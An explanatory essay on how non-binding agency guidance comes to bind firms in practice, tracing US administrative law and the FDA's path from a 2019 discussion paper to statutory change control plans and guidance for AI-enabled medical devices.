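# How Non-Binding Guidance Becomes Binding on AI: Medical Software, Bank Models and Frontier AI

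## What "binding" means and why firms obey documents that are not law

Soft law means written norms that have no legal force of their own, such as agency guidance, codes of practice, technical standards and companies' voluntary commitments. Much of what developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do to manage risk began in such documents. Some of these documents harden, meaning that officials, firms or courts come to treat them as requirements, either in practice or because a legislature later writes them into law. Makers of medical software encounter hardened guidance when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews their products, and banks encounter it when examiners inspect their models. The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, started with safety promises that no law required.

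A document can be binding in two senses. It is legally binding if a court or an agency can penalise a firm for ignoring it, and binding in practice if the consequences of ignoring it are more than the firm can accept. Documents are often binding in only one of these senses.

### The ladder of legal force

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance from a research centre in Montreal, divides the field into hard law (statutes and government regulations) and soft law (standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles). A more detailed classification has five levels.

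Statutes, which legislatures enact, are at the top of the hierarchy. Regulations come next, and agencies make them under powers that statutes give them. In the United States this usually requires notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposal, invites public comments and issues a reasoned final text. American lawyers call the result a legislative rule, and a firm that violates it breaks the law. Guidance ranks third. It explains how an agency reads the law or what the agency recommends, and the agency can issue it without notice and comment. Consensus standards are fourth. They are technical documents agreed on by committees of industry, government and other experts, for example at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Voluntary commitments, at the bottom, are promises that a firm makes itself and can usually rewrite.

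Comparative studies tend to sort documents by legal status because it is easy to look up. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched the legal and policy texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no frontier developer. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) in four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They conclude that the jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Sixteen had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law.

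Force here means legal status, which is the right measure for finding out who owes a legal duty. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample puts a binding duty to evaluate on a model developer. But legal status doesn't show how firms respond to the non-binding 78 percent. Schwab and colleagues observe that definitions of general-purpose AI cluster in guidance and strategy documents, "where precision carries the least consequence". That is true if a document's consequences depend on its legal status, but in many fields of US regulation they do not, and a definition in guidance can determine how a company spends millions.

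### How US courts tell guidance from a disguised rule

The legal distinction between binding rules and guidance comes from section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs rulemaking by US federal agencies. An agency proposing a rule must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, stating its legal authority and the substance of the proposal. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* exempts "interpretative rules, general statements of policy" and a few other things from this requirement. An interpretative rule gives the agency's reading of the law, and a policy statement announces how the agency plans to use its discretion.

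There is general agreement that policy statements must not bind. Parrillo (2018) told a House committee that there is "inconsistency and confusion in the case law" on interpretative rules, and many courts let an agency apply them as rigidly as regulations. Guidance is usually exempted from notice-and-comment rulemaking on the grounds that it stays tentative, so a firm can ask to take a different approach and the agency must give it a fair hearing.

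Randolph (2000), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, considered guidance from an agency that had already made up its mind. He traced one requirement from statute to regulation to guidance. In 1990 Congress required major sources of air pollution to hold operating permits, which states issue and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can block. In 1992 EPA made a regulation under which a permit had to add periodic testing if the underlying emission standard contained none. In 1998 two EPA officials signed a 19-page guidance document that went further, requiring states to judge whether the testing already in most existing standards was good enough and to add more where it was not. Power companies and trade associations from the chemical and petroleum industries sued.

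EPA replied that the court had nothing to review because the guidance bound nobody, and pointed to a closing disclaimer that the policies were "intended solely as guidance". Randolph called the disclaimer boilerplate that EPA had attached to all its guidance since 1991, and wrote that the rest of the document "reads like a ukase", a decree of the Russian tsars. In his view, a document is binding "for all practical purposes" if the agency treats it as controlling in the field, handles it like a regulation, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and state officials to believe that it will reject permits that don't comply. State officials were already using EPA's text to demand continuous smoke monitors where the standard required a trained human observer.

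The guidance's practical force got the companies a hearing, but they won because EPA had also changed the content of its regulation. Under the 1992 text, a standard with a yearly smokestack test needed nothing more. Under the guidance, a state could require twelve tests a year instead of one, and the companies said a single test could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The court held that the guidance amended the regulation, which EPA could do only through the rulemaking procedure.

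Few firms use the opinion in court, though it appears to give them a strong argument. One reason is that agencies have learned to word their guidance to avoid such challenges. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), the main empirical study of the subject, found that judges look mostly for mandatory wording, such as "shall" instead of "may". It found only one appellate decision that clearly rested on an agency's rigid conduct alone. To prove rigidity, a firm needs evidence of how officials behaved across many cases, and a lawyer for medical device makers told Parrillo that such questions of fact are "hard to overcome". The other reason is that a company waiting for an agency's approval can rarely risk suing that agency, so the firms under the most pressure are among the least likely to sue. Court cases are therefore a poor sample of how guidance works.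 By the estimates Parrillo cites, agencies produce twenty to two hundred times as many pages of guidance as of regulations.

### Why firms follow guidance

To study how guidance works outside the courts, Parrillo interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, with support from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. About a quarter were career officials, 48 percent worked in industry and 19 percent in non-profit groups and unions. Nearly half were experts on EPA or the FDA, and the rest knew the regulators of workplace safety, energy, farming, aviation, health care and banking. Interviewees suggested further interviewees, which helps find people who know an unwritten practice but is a poor way to measure how common it is. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thought the fluid method well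 suited to such a fluid subject. The study can show how pressure to follow guidance arises and where it is stronger, but not what share of guidance is binding in practice.

The pressure to follow guidance is greatest when a firm needs the agency's approval. Such a firm will study any hint of what the agency wants, especially if the criteria are vague, a failed application is expensive to redo, or officials control how long the decision takes. FDA review is the classic case, but pesticides show the mechanism clearly because the maker's position changes on the day EPA registers the product. An EPA official told Parrillo that before registration, the maker runs the studies that EPA's guidance recommends. After registration, EPA can remove the product only through a lengthy proceeding, and the maker can answer further requests with "thanks, we're not interested". The threat of delay alone can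 be enough to make a firm comply. Carmakers need a certificate for each new model and can't wait a year or two while a competitor sells. A paper mill, by contrast, argues with the agency, because its old emissions permit stays valid until the new one arrives if it applies for renewal on time.

Firms under continuous supervision follow guidance to earn their inspectors' trust. Where the rules are so complicated that every firm breaks a few, that trust helps a firm's lapses pass as honest mistakes. Banks are the prime example. An environmental counsel at a Fortune 100 company described good relations with EPA as an "investment" that the company might later need to "cash in". Parrillo cites some statistical support from a study of six states in the 1990s, in which companies with cleaner enforcement records received their pollution permits faster. Several interviewees thought the fear of annoying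 officials was exaggerated, and a lawyer who deals with the agency that runs Medicare called it "overwrought". Even so, an exaggerated fear of retaliation affects a firm's behavior much as a justified one does.

The people who read guidance inside a firm are often compliance officers rather than lawyers. Federal sentencing guidelines have encouraged companies to build compliance programmes since 1991, and large firms have hired compliance officers by the hundred. These officers turn what the agency publishes into internal procedure, and many see no point in asking whether it is a rule or only advice. The general counsel of a Fortune 500 company could not remember a colleague ever asking whether the firm might decline to follow a piece of guidance. As Parrillo says, the evidence here is thinner because companies disclose little about who makes such decisions.

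The remaining pressure is the cost of a dispute. Parrillo breaks it into four parts, which can be combined in a formula. A firm gains by departing from guidance only if the benefit exceeds *p* × (*c* + *q* × *s*), where *p* is the chance that the agency notices and acts, *c* the cost of the proceeding whatever its outcome, *q* the chance of losing, and *s* the sanction. A large enough *s* can deter a firm even when *p* and *q* are small. The US health department can exclude a hospital from Medicare, which usually forces it to close, and it excludes three to four thousand people and firms of all kinds each year. A provider threatened with exclusion will settle rather than test its own reading of the law. Bad publicity can make *c* large too. In accounting fraud cases, the fall in a company's market value has been about seven times the penalties and damages, though studies of pollution cases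 find no such extra loss.

Only four interviewees cited judges' deference to agencies as a reason for following guidance. This suggests that the pressure to follow guidance eased little when the Supreme Court ended the best-known form of that deference in 2024.

The study's most persuasive evidence comes from places where these pressures are missing. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration approves nothing in advance and has so few inspectors that an average employer can expect a visit about once a century. Its fines often run to $3,000 to $5,000. A former senior regional official said that the average construction company or manufacturer followed the agency's guidance "not at all", although large companies with safety departments paid more attention. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the large banks that the agency examines usually read its guidance and act on it, while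 payday lenders and debt collectors, many of which never see an examiner, often "hope the agency will never find them".

In their map of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues report that almost none of the evaluation bodies they found has power to act on its findings. Non-binding provisions that depend on those bodies are probably as weak as their legal status suggests. The same words could be very strong if they came from a regulator that licenses products or examines firms, but a count by legal status would put both in the same category.

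### Whether officials intend to coerce

In 1992 the legal scholar Robert Anthony argued that agencies often deliberately used guidance to bind the public while pretending otherwise. Courts and politicians repeated the accusation. Parrillo accepts that the coercion is often real but rejects most of the charge that agencies intend it and hide it. The pressures come from the statutes that set up approvals, inspections and penalties, and they affect firms whatever officials intend. If guidance were improper merely because officials knew about these pressures, most agencies could never issue any.

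An agency can still release a firm from its guidance, and critics most resent its refusals to do so. Parrillo found that agencies refuse for mundane reasons. Competitors protest when one firm gets an exception, members of Congress and journalists suspect a favour, other firms ask for the same treatment, and each request takes staff time and needs a senior official's signature. According to a former senior EPA official, colleagues might tell a company, "You're right, but there's nothing I can do for you." Parrillo's remedy is "principled flexibility", in which the agency gives written public reasons for each exception and then extends it to every similar case. This requires money and management that many agencies lack.

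Parrillo's finding on intent calls for some caution, because 93 of the 135 interviewees were current or former agency officials, and people judge their own motives generously. The structural argument survives this objection because it does not depend on anyone's account of what they meant. It is harder to dismiss the narrower charge that officials choose guidance over rulemaking because it takes fewer resources and works nearly as well. Parrillo grants that senior officials probably know about the pressures, but answers that courts long ago stopped asking whether a policy's impact was big enough to require a regulation. That addresses the legal objection but does not settle whether officials choose guidance for this reason. Parrillo also found officials who refused exceptions because they thought the guidance was right, and regards this as the clearest case for making a proper regulation.

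### Guidance as a service to firms

The head of a large law firm's FDA practice told Parrillo that companies objected far more often to reviewers who ignored guidance than to reviewers who followed it too closely. A company about to spend heavily on a product may care more about getting an answer before it invests than about what the answer is. It also wants its competitors to bear the same costs. When refrigerator makers found that a rival was running a required energy test less strictly than they were, they "cried bloody murder", and the Department of Energy issued guidance so that everyone would test the same way.

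So industry often asks for guidance to harden into fixed rules, especially companies that have already paid to comply. The complaint about coercion can still be valid, because a firm can want a fixed rule and dislike the one it gets. One food and drug lawyer, asked whether the FDA should be more flexible, said it depended on the client. The people whom the regulation protects may have the least say. When guidance promises lenient treatment, firms act on it at once, and in most individual cases nobody argues the other side.

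Soft law acquires force by these routes:

- An agency that must approve a product judges the application against its own guidance or a recognised standard.
- Examiners who keep coming back criticise firms that depart from the guidance.
- Compliance staff write the document into the firm's internal procedures.
- The likely cost of a dispute makes departure a bad bet.
- A legislature or agency cites an outside standard in a statute or regulation.
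- A legislature turns the content of guidance or voluntary promises into legal duties.
- Customers, insurers or business partners demand compliance by contract.
- Courts use the document to judge whether a firm took reasonable care, or a statute protects firms that followed it.

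## From discussion paper to statute: medical software that changes after approval

The FDA's policy on medical software that learns began in April 2019 with a discussion paper, a document that proposes an approach and asks for views before any draft guidance exists. The paper introduced the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA authorises such a plan together with a device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, three months before the FDA published its first draft guidance on the subject.

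### Why learning software did not fit the existing rules

Devices that need FDA review reach the US market by three main routes. In a 510(k) notification, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that have no predicate but do not pose the highest risks. It lets the FDA write special controls, which are binding requirements for that kind of device. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the riskiest devices.

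Under FDA regulations, a maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplement. These rules work for products that change rarely. But machine-learning software can improve every time its maker retrains it on new data, and each retraining could require another review.

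Most of the algorithms the FDA had authorised by 2019 were "locked", meaning they always give the same output for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes as it learns, so it might pass a scan as normal in January and flag the identical scan in June. In the 2019 paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, the FDA conceded that traditional device regulation "was not designed for" such technologies.

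### What the FDA proposed in 2019

The plan in the discussion paper had two parts. In the "pre-specifications", the maker would list the changes it expected to make, which would define a "region of potential changes" around the original device. In the "algorithm change protocol", it would explain how it would collect data, retrain the algorithm, test the result and release it. If a later change stayed within both parts, the maker would record it and release the new version. If not, the FDA might carry out a "focused review" of a revised plan or require a new submission.

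The FDA judged how far a device's use could change with a grid borrowed from an international forum of device regulators. The grid classifies software by how much its output matters to a medical decision, from informing it to making a diagnosis, and by how serious the patient's condition is. The FDA was willing to allow some changes. In one of its hypothetical cases, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious films up the radiologist's queue. Once the software reached an agreed accuracy, the maker could also let it alert nurses directly. But the maker could not use the same plan to turn it into a pneumonia detector, and a program that tracks healing scars could not become one that diagnoses melanoma.

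Besides a plan, the FDA expected makers to monitor how their software performed in real use and to report to the agency periodically. It envisaged assessing a company's whole "culture of quality" as well as its individual products.

The discussion paper had no legal force. The FDA wrote that it "is not a draft guidance" and that the approach might need "additional statutory authority to implement fully". The paper ended with 18 questions, including what a plan should contain and how the agency should handle changes the plan didn't cover.

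Comments closed on 3 June 2019. JD Supra (2019), a platform for legal commentary, reported over one hundred comments from manufacturers, industry associations and others. The FDA later referred to "hundreds". Support varied, and commenters mostly urged the agency to work with the groups already writing industry standards and to clarify its expectations.

### The first plan came before the rules for plans

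The FDA used the idea before there was a statute or guidance on it. In February 2020 it announced that it had authorised the first cardiac ultrasound software that uses AI to guide the user. The authorisation, made through the De Novo route, included a PCCP. The agency had already tried similar plans for some genetic sequencing tests.

The agency answered the 2019 comments in its action plan of January 2021, which sets out the feedback alongside the agency's planned actions. Commenters broadly agreed with the kinds of change the discussion paper covered and suggested more. They asked what a focused review would involve and how long it would take. They also wanted common standards for good machine-learning practice, better methods for finding bias, and clarity about monitoring, including the amount of data that makers would have to give the agency.

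In reply, the FDA promised draft guidance on PCCPs, which it aimed to publish in 2021. It also promised a workshop on labelling and support for research on bias. The action plan gave makers no new duties or permissions. The draft guidance arrived more than a year late, after Congress had changed the law.

### What Congress enacted

On 29 December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in a large spending law. The section's heading in the U.S. Code, "Predetermined change control plans for devices", uses the discussion paper's term. FDA officials have since described the provision as consistent with what the agency had said for several years. The shared name is good evidence that the agency's non-binding papers supplied the idea, but it doesn't show who persuaded Congress to adopt it.

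Under the statute, a supplement "shall not be required" for a change to an approved device if the change is consistent with an approved plan. A parallel provision removes the need for a new 510(k). The FDA "may" approve or clear a plan, so no maker is entitled to have one accepted. But once the agency has accepted a plan, it cannot demand a new submission for a change that follows it. Makers who had relied on the FDA's reading of its older powers now had statutory protection.

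Congress also required that the device be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get a weak product authorised on the promise of a better version. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require a plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

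Another provision keeps a chain of products from moving steadily away from anything the FDA has examined. If a maker changes its device five times under a plan and a competitor wants to use that device as a predicate, the competitor must compare its product with the version that the FDA originally reviewed. The changed device can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

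Section 515C is broader than the 2019 proposal in one respect, since it covers all devices that go through these two routes, including those with no software. It is narrower in others, since it contains no general duty to report real-world performance, no assessment of a company's culture, and no mention of the De Novo route, for which the FDA relies on a different section of the Act.

The statute also does not explain how to write a plan, and it does not mention training data, test sets or acceptance criteria. Even so, Paulsen (2024), in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, a set of slides by an FDA official, called section 515C "in effect and self-executing" while the guidance on AI devices was still a draft. A maker could therefore submit a legally valid plan before the FDA had settled its advice on what makes a good plan, but it had good reason to read the draft first.

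### The draft guidance of April 2023

That draft, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, came out on 3 April 2023 with 90 days for comment. Its cover carried the words "Not for Implementation". At a webinar ten days later, FDA staff said they had kept the components of the 2019 plan but renamed them. The pre-specifications became the "description of modifications" and the algorithm change protocol became the "modification protocol". An "impact assessment", which the discussion paper had treated only in passing, became a separate third part.

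The draft covered only machine-learning devices. It allowed for changes made by people or automatically by the software. It also allowed local versions, so that a diagnostic program could adapt to the patients of one hospital.

FDA staff stressed that a PCCP was "fully optional". A maker could still send in a new submission for each significant change. But the staff added that the team reviewing a device would decide whether the proposed changes belonged in a plan and what evidence they needed. The people who wrote or applied the FDA's recommendations would therefore judge any plan a maker submitted, and the maker would need their agreement before it could sell the device with that plan.

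### How comment on guidance differs from comment on a rule

The FDA's "good guidance practices" regulation (21 CFR 10.115) governs how the agency issues guidance. The agency normally publishes a draft and invites comments before issuing guidance that interprets the law in a new way, changes policy significantly or raises a complex scientific question. It can issue guidance on minor matters immediately and take comments afterwards. Anyone may comment on any FDA guidance at any time, though the agency warns that it may not act on a late comment until it next revises the document.

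This resembles notice-and-comment rulemaking, but the agency owes commenters much less. When it makes a rule, it must answer significant objections and explain its choices, or a court can strike down the rule. When it finalises guidance, it reviews the comments and makes the changes it thinks appropriate. In its December 2024 notice on the PCCP guidance, the FDA covered the comments and its revisions in one paragraph. It listed the subjects it had clarified but did not say which suggestions it had rejected, or why.

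Commenters mostly asked for detail. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025), a set of slides for a webinar on the final text, lists requests to clarify the scope, the terms for different data sets, the contents of labels, and the types of submission that could establish or modify a plan. Commenters also wanted the guidance to include more kinds of change, more on monitoring after sale, and more worked examples.

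The FDA met many of these requests. It added an example of an imaging system sold with a drug, revised its advice on which changes might qualify, and said that a shorter form of 510(k) could sometimes be enough to modify a plan. It also recommended that manufacturers use the label to tell users that a device has a plan and to describe the changes already made under it.

The policy barely changed between the draft and the final guidance. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of the same webinar, an FDA presenter said that the policy "remains substantially similar to that of the draft guidance" and that the flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission was the same. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, a post on a blog about FDA law, thought that the required components and the types of eligible change were much the same, and that the most noteworthy difference was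 the title, which now referred to AI instead of machine learning. The law firm King & Spalding also found the two texts "largely consistent".

Some of the changes between the draft and final text had causes other than public comments. King & Spalding thought that several process changes brought the guidance into line with a separate draft on PCCPs for all devices, which the FDA had published in August 2024. The new definitions of AI and machine learning came from a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Simply counting the changes would therefore overstate what commenters achieved.

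Comments may have had more influence than the small changes suggest. The 2019 paper had already given companies a chance to shape the policy before the FDA wrote a draft, and many of them liked what it proposed. Companies that got what they wanted at that stage would have had little left to ask for when the draft came out. One docket isn't enough to tell whether companies influenced the policy early or simply agreed with it. A researcher would have to compare what each group requested in 2019 with what appeared in 2023, and do the same for guidance on which industry and the FDA disagreed.

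Industry and patients also took part in different ways. Manufacturers and their associations wrote comments, and the FDA named industry as the intended audience of both webinars. The agency sought patients' views separately, at an advisory committee meeting in October 2020 and a workshop on transparency a year later. The recommendations on labels address a concern raised there about what users need to know about a device that changes. But patients had no product waiting for approval, so they had less reason to follow a technical text through five years of revisions.

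### The three parts of a plan, and an example

The final guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), appeared on 4 December 2024. It recommends a plan in three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should have. It also states whether people or software will make the change, and whether every user will get the same version.
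- The modification protocol sets out the methods for each change, under four headings: managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and releasing updates. It includes the criteria that a new version must meet.
- The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change, weighs benefits against risks, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

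FDA staff advise makers to list only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. In the 2019 paper, the FDA was willing to consider a plan for extending software to a new patient population, but only within the broad intended use in the original authorisation. The final policy seems somewhat tighter, since the example in the 2025 slides is a subpopulation within the group for which the FDA had already authorised the device.

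Suppose a company sells software that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans, and the FDA has authorised it for scanners from two manufacturers. The company's description of modifications lists one change, which is to add scanners from other manufacturers that produce the same type of image. The FDA says a plan may cover this sort of change.

The protocol requires the company to collect scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. Expert radiologists decide which scans show bleeding, and the developers never see the test set. After retraining, the company measures sensitivity, the share of real bleeds that the software flags. It may release the new version only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is at least 90 percent. A similar limit applies to false alarms. The impact assessment identifies the risk that training on new scanners could make the software worse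 on old ones, so the protocol also requires a fresh test on the old scanners.

The company first retrains the software for manufacturer C. The test set contains 400 scans with bleeding, and the software flags 376 of them, or 94 percent. The standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 400), or about 1.2 percentage points, which gives an interval from 91.7 to 96.3 percent. If the software also passes the other tests, the change falls within the plan. The company then updates the label, records the change in its quality system and releases the new version without another FDA review.

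For manufacturer D, the software flags 368 of 400 bleeds, or 92 percent. The interval starts at 89.3 percent, just below the limit. The plan lists this change, but the result does not meet the plan's criteria, so the company cannot use the plan to release it. Adding skull fracture detection would fall outside the plan because the description of modifications doesn't mention fractures. Either change would probably need a new submission.

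One of the FDA's own examples works the same way. An imaging system highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug, and its plan allows faster detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. Without a new submission, the maker can retrain the software to process images 20 percent faster with equivalent accuracy. The maker does need a new submission to adapt the software for a different dose of the drug, because the plan does not include that change.

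### How an optional plan binds its maker

The final guidance carries the usual statement that it "is not binding on FDA or the public". A maker does not have to submit a plan, and may propose one in a different form if it satisfies the statute and regulations. But once the FDA authorises a plan, a maker who uses it to change the device must follow it. According to the FDA, departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in violation of the Act, and the agency could seek a seizure or an injunction.

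So the company in the example could be in serious legal trouble if it released the version for manufacturer D, even though no statute or regulation mentions a 90 percent limit. The company set that limit itself in a voluntary document, following non-binding advice, and the FDA's authorisation then gave it legal consequences. The company can still skip a planned change or seek separate permission for it, and the FDA does not treat either as a departure from the plan.

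The FDA also has some leverage while it negotiates the plan with the maker. It expects reviewers and makers to revise plans together. If they cannot agree, the agency may authorise the device on condition that the maker withdraws the plan, according to Paulsen and colleagues. The maker can then sell its product but loses the faster route for later changes, so a company that expects to retrain its software frequently may prefer to accept the reviewer's terms.

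The FDA can easily revise the guidance on which those terms rest, whereas only Congress can amend Section 515C. The agency reissued the guidance eight months later, on 18 August 2025 according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. By then, President Trump had revoked the executive order from which the December text took its definitions. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) still recommends the same three components for the same three review routes. It has no more legal force than the earlier version, and plans remain optional.

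### The sequence starts again with generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA returned to the first stage with a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. Like the 2019 discussion paper, it is not binding. The paper, in docket FDA-2026-N-7874, proposes sorting these devices by risk along two axes. It drew hundreds of comments, and the FDA plans to follow it with draft guidance.

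Generative models may be harder to fit into a change plan. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that a maker can test, which suits software that answers one question about one type of scan. A model that responds to open-ended questions can change in many ways at once, and retraining that improves one kind of answer may worsen another. In her 2024 slides, Paulsen raised a related problem with algorithms that update themselves. The FDA would want to know how specific the changes could be, what limits the plan put on automatic updates, and how the maker would monitor performance across sites.

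The FDA can impose some requirements before it finishes any guidance. Paulsen noted that generative AI may raise new safety questions that send a device down the De Novo route, where the agency could include a monitoring plan in the special controls. The agency already did something similar when it authorised an AI tool that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It required a plan for managing performance after sale, and that requirement applies to the whole device type. Makers of later sepsis tools of that type will also have to meet it, whatever happens to the discussion paper.

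## How product review and technical standards turn FDA advice into requirements

The maker of a new device that needs FDA review must file a submission, though including a change control plan is optional. It cannot sell the device until the reviewers are satisfied, and they judge the submission partly by the agency's own guidance.

### What happens to a submission

The law gives reviewers only a general test for each of the three routes: substantial equivalence for a 510(k), manageable risks for De Novo, and reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for premarket approval. A device with AI can be substantially equivalent to one without it if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. No statute specifies how many scans a company must test its software on, or how many hospitals the scans must come from, so companies look to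 guidance for that.

FDA review of a 510(k) begins with an acceptance check. The agency has 15 days to check whether the application is complete, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, and the substantive review does not start if it isn't. The checklists are in FDA's *Refuse to Accept Policy for 510(k)s*, which is non-binding guidance. Companies generally supported the policy when the agency drafted it in 2012, but some thought the criteria were too subjective and strayed into the substance of the review, as Medtech Insight's *Industry Says FDA's "Refuse To Accept" 510(k) Guidance Is Too Subjective* reported.

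Since October 2023, nearly all 510(k) applicants have had to use an electronic template. Congress let the FDA set the format through guidance, so this is a rare case of legally binding guidance. The share of 510(k)s that failed the first check fell from 20.5 percent in fiscal 2023 to 5.4 percent in fiscal 2024, then rose to 7.2 percent in fiscal 2025, according to the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). The template probably explains much of the fall, because it shows applicants which sections they have left empty.

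After the FDA accepts an application, its reviewers try to settle small problems by phone or email. For a serious problem, they send a deficiency letter, which puts the application on hold until the company answers. A deficiency is "major" if it would prevent authorisation if left unresolved.

The FDA accepted 3,867 of the 510(k)s it received in fiscal 2025. By the end of June 2026, it had found 3,234 of those devices substantially equivalent and 143 not equivalent. Another 386 applications, more than twice the number of formal refusals, had ended without a decision because the company withdrew or the FDA deleted the file, which it does when a company fails to respond.

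The decided cases took an average of 1.69 review cycles and 141 days, of which the FDA used 76 and the companies 66 (figures are rounded). The agency aims to decide 95 percent of 510(k)s within 90 days, counting only its own days. It has met that target so far for fiscal 2025 applications, but a company can still wait much longer than 90 days. Premarket approval is slower. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, cited an average of about 599 days for original approvals in the first half of 2026.

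These figures cover all kinds of devices and don't give the reasons for each letter, so they can't show how much delay comes from departing from guidance. They show only how much time a company risks losing if it doesn't persuade its reviewer.

### How a recommendation becomes standard content

Suppose the company that makes the brain-bleed software from the previous section reports in its original 510(k) that the software found 373 of 400 bleeds, a sensitivity of 93 percent, with no breakdown by scanner. The software could still miss far more bleeds on one manufacturer's scanners than on another's. If 300 of the bleeds were on scans from manufacturer A's machines and the software caught 291 of them (97 percent), it caught only 82 of the other 100, which were on scans from manufacturer B's.

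A reviewer who wants the breakdown will write a deficiency. FDA's *Developing and Responding to Deficiencies in Accordance with the Least Burdensome Provisions* (2022) recommends that the reviewer acknowledge what the company sent, identify the problem, explain how it affects the decision, and ask for specific information. The company can supply the breakdown, argue that the issue doesn't affect the decision, or offer other evidence, such as a bench test, and explain why it is good enough.

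All three answers are legitimate, but supplying the results is usually safest, because an argument or a substitute may lead to another round of questions. If the company already has the data, arguing is hardly worth the time. It will probably include the breakdown in its next submission before the FDA asks, and its lawyers and consultants will advise other clients to do the same.

The device industry asked reviewers to tie their requests to published documents. Companies pay fees that support device review, and the FDA negotiates performance goals with them every five years. The industry association AdvaMed (2016), summarizing one such agreement worth $999.5 million to the agency, listed clearer deficiency letters among the gains. Each letter would cite a specific rule, guidance or standard, or a specific scientific issue. The current agreement requires the FDA to state the basis for 75 percent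 of deficiencies in fiscal 2023, rising to 95 percent in fiscal 2027, and annual audits measure its performance.

Companies wanted protection from reviewers who asked for things out of curiosity or habit. Congress had a similar concern, and the "least burdensome" provisions it first enacted in 1997 now limit the FDA to the minimum information it needs for a decision. The reform made reviewers more predictable, but it probably also made guidance harder to ignore. A reviewer who has to justify a request will naturally look for a published recommendation, because a supervisor can easily approve a request based on one and the company will find it hard to call the request arbitrary.

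The FDA defines a "specific reference" as a statute, a final rule, final guidance or a recognised standard, so draft guidance doesn't qualify. A reviewer shouldn't cite a draft as the basis for a deficiency, but can ask for exactly what the draft recommends by explaining the scientific issue. In the example, the reviewer could justify the request by pointing to the possible difference between scanners.

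### The January 2025 draft on AI devices

The FDA published its main advice on AI submissions on 7 January 2025, after missing its own deadline of September 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers the original submission in all three routes. Its cover is marked "Not for Implementation", and inside the agency says it uses "should" for things it suggests but does not require.

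The FDA recommends that the maker state that the device uses AI, describe its inputs and outputs, and explain how much of the clinical work it automates. The maker should also say where the training and test data came from, how experts established the right answers, and how well the data represent the intended patients. Test results should normally be broken down by factors such as sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment. The maker doesn't need enough patients in each subgroup for a statistically conclusive result unless it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. If it has no demographic data, it should explain why and say how it has controlled the resulting risk.

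Under that last recommendation, a company can leave out the analysis, but it then has to justify the omission, and a reviewer may reject the justification. The FDA also reserves the right to request more information than the draft lists.

Advisers told companies to follow the draft straight away. WCG, a clinical research company, recommended aligning with it early to avoid costly delays. Scott, Prebula and Kontos wrote in *AI as health care*, an article from the law firm Hogan Lovells, that developers were "encouraged – and increasingly expected" to describe their models openly, test them on representative populations and monitor them after sale. NSF, a certification body, wrote more generally that new guidance documents "always mean new requirements". All three sell help with compliance, so they have a reason to make guidance sound compulsory.

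*AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (Lenz, 2025), a post on an FDA law blog by a device regulation specialist, is a better source. Lenz wrote that the agency had previously said little about what an original AI submission should contain, and that applicants "have been surprised by lengthy requests for additional information". She thought setting out the expectations was a good step, but she called the level of detail "extensive and burdensome" and found the demands on data management especially hard.

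By her account, reviewers were already asking for this material before any guidance recommended it, and the FDA writes that the draft draws on its experience of reviewing AI devices. Many of these demands therefore existed before the draft, which gave companies advance notice so they could meet them before a reviewer paused the review. The draft has certainly influenced the advice that companies receive, but its effect on their testing is harder to establish because full submissions are normally confidential.

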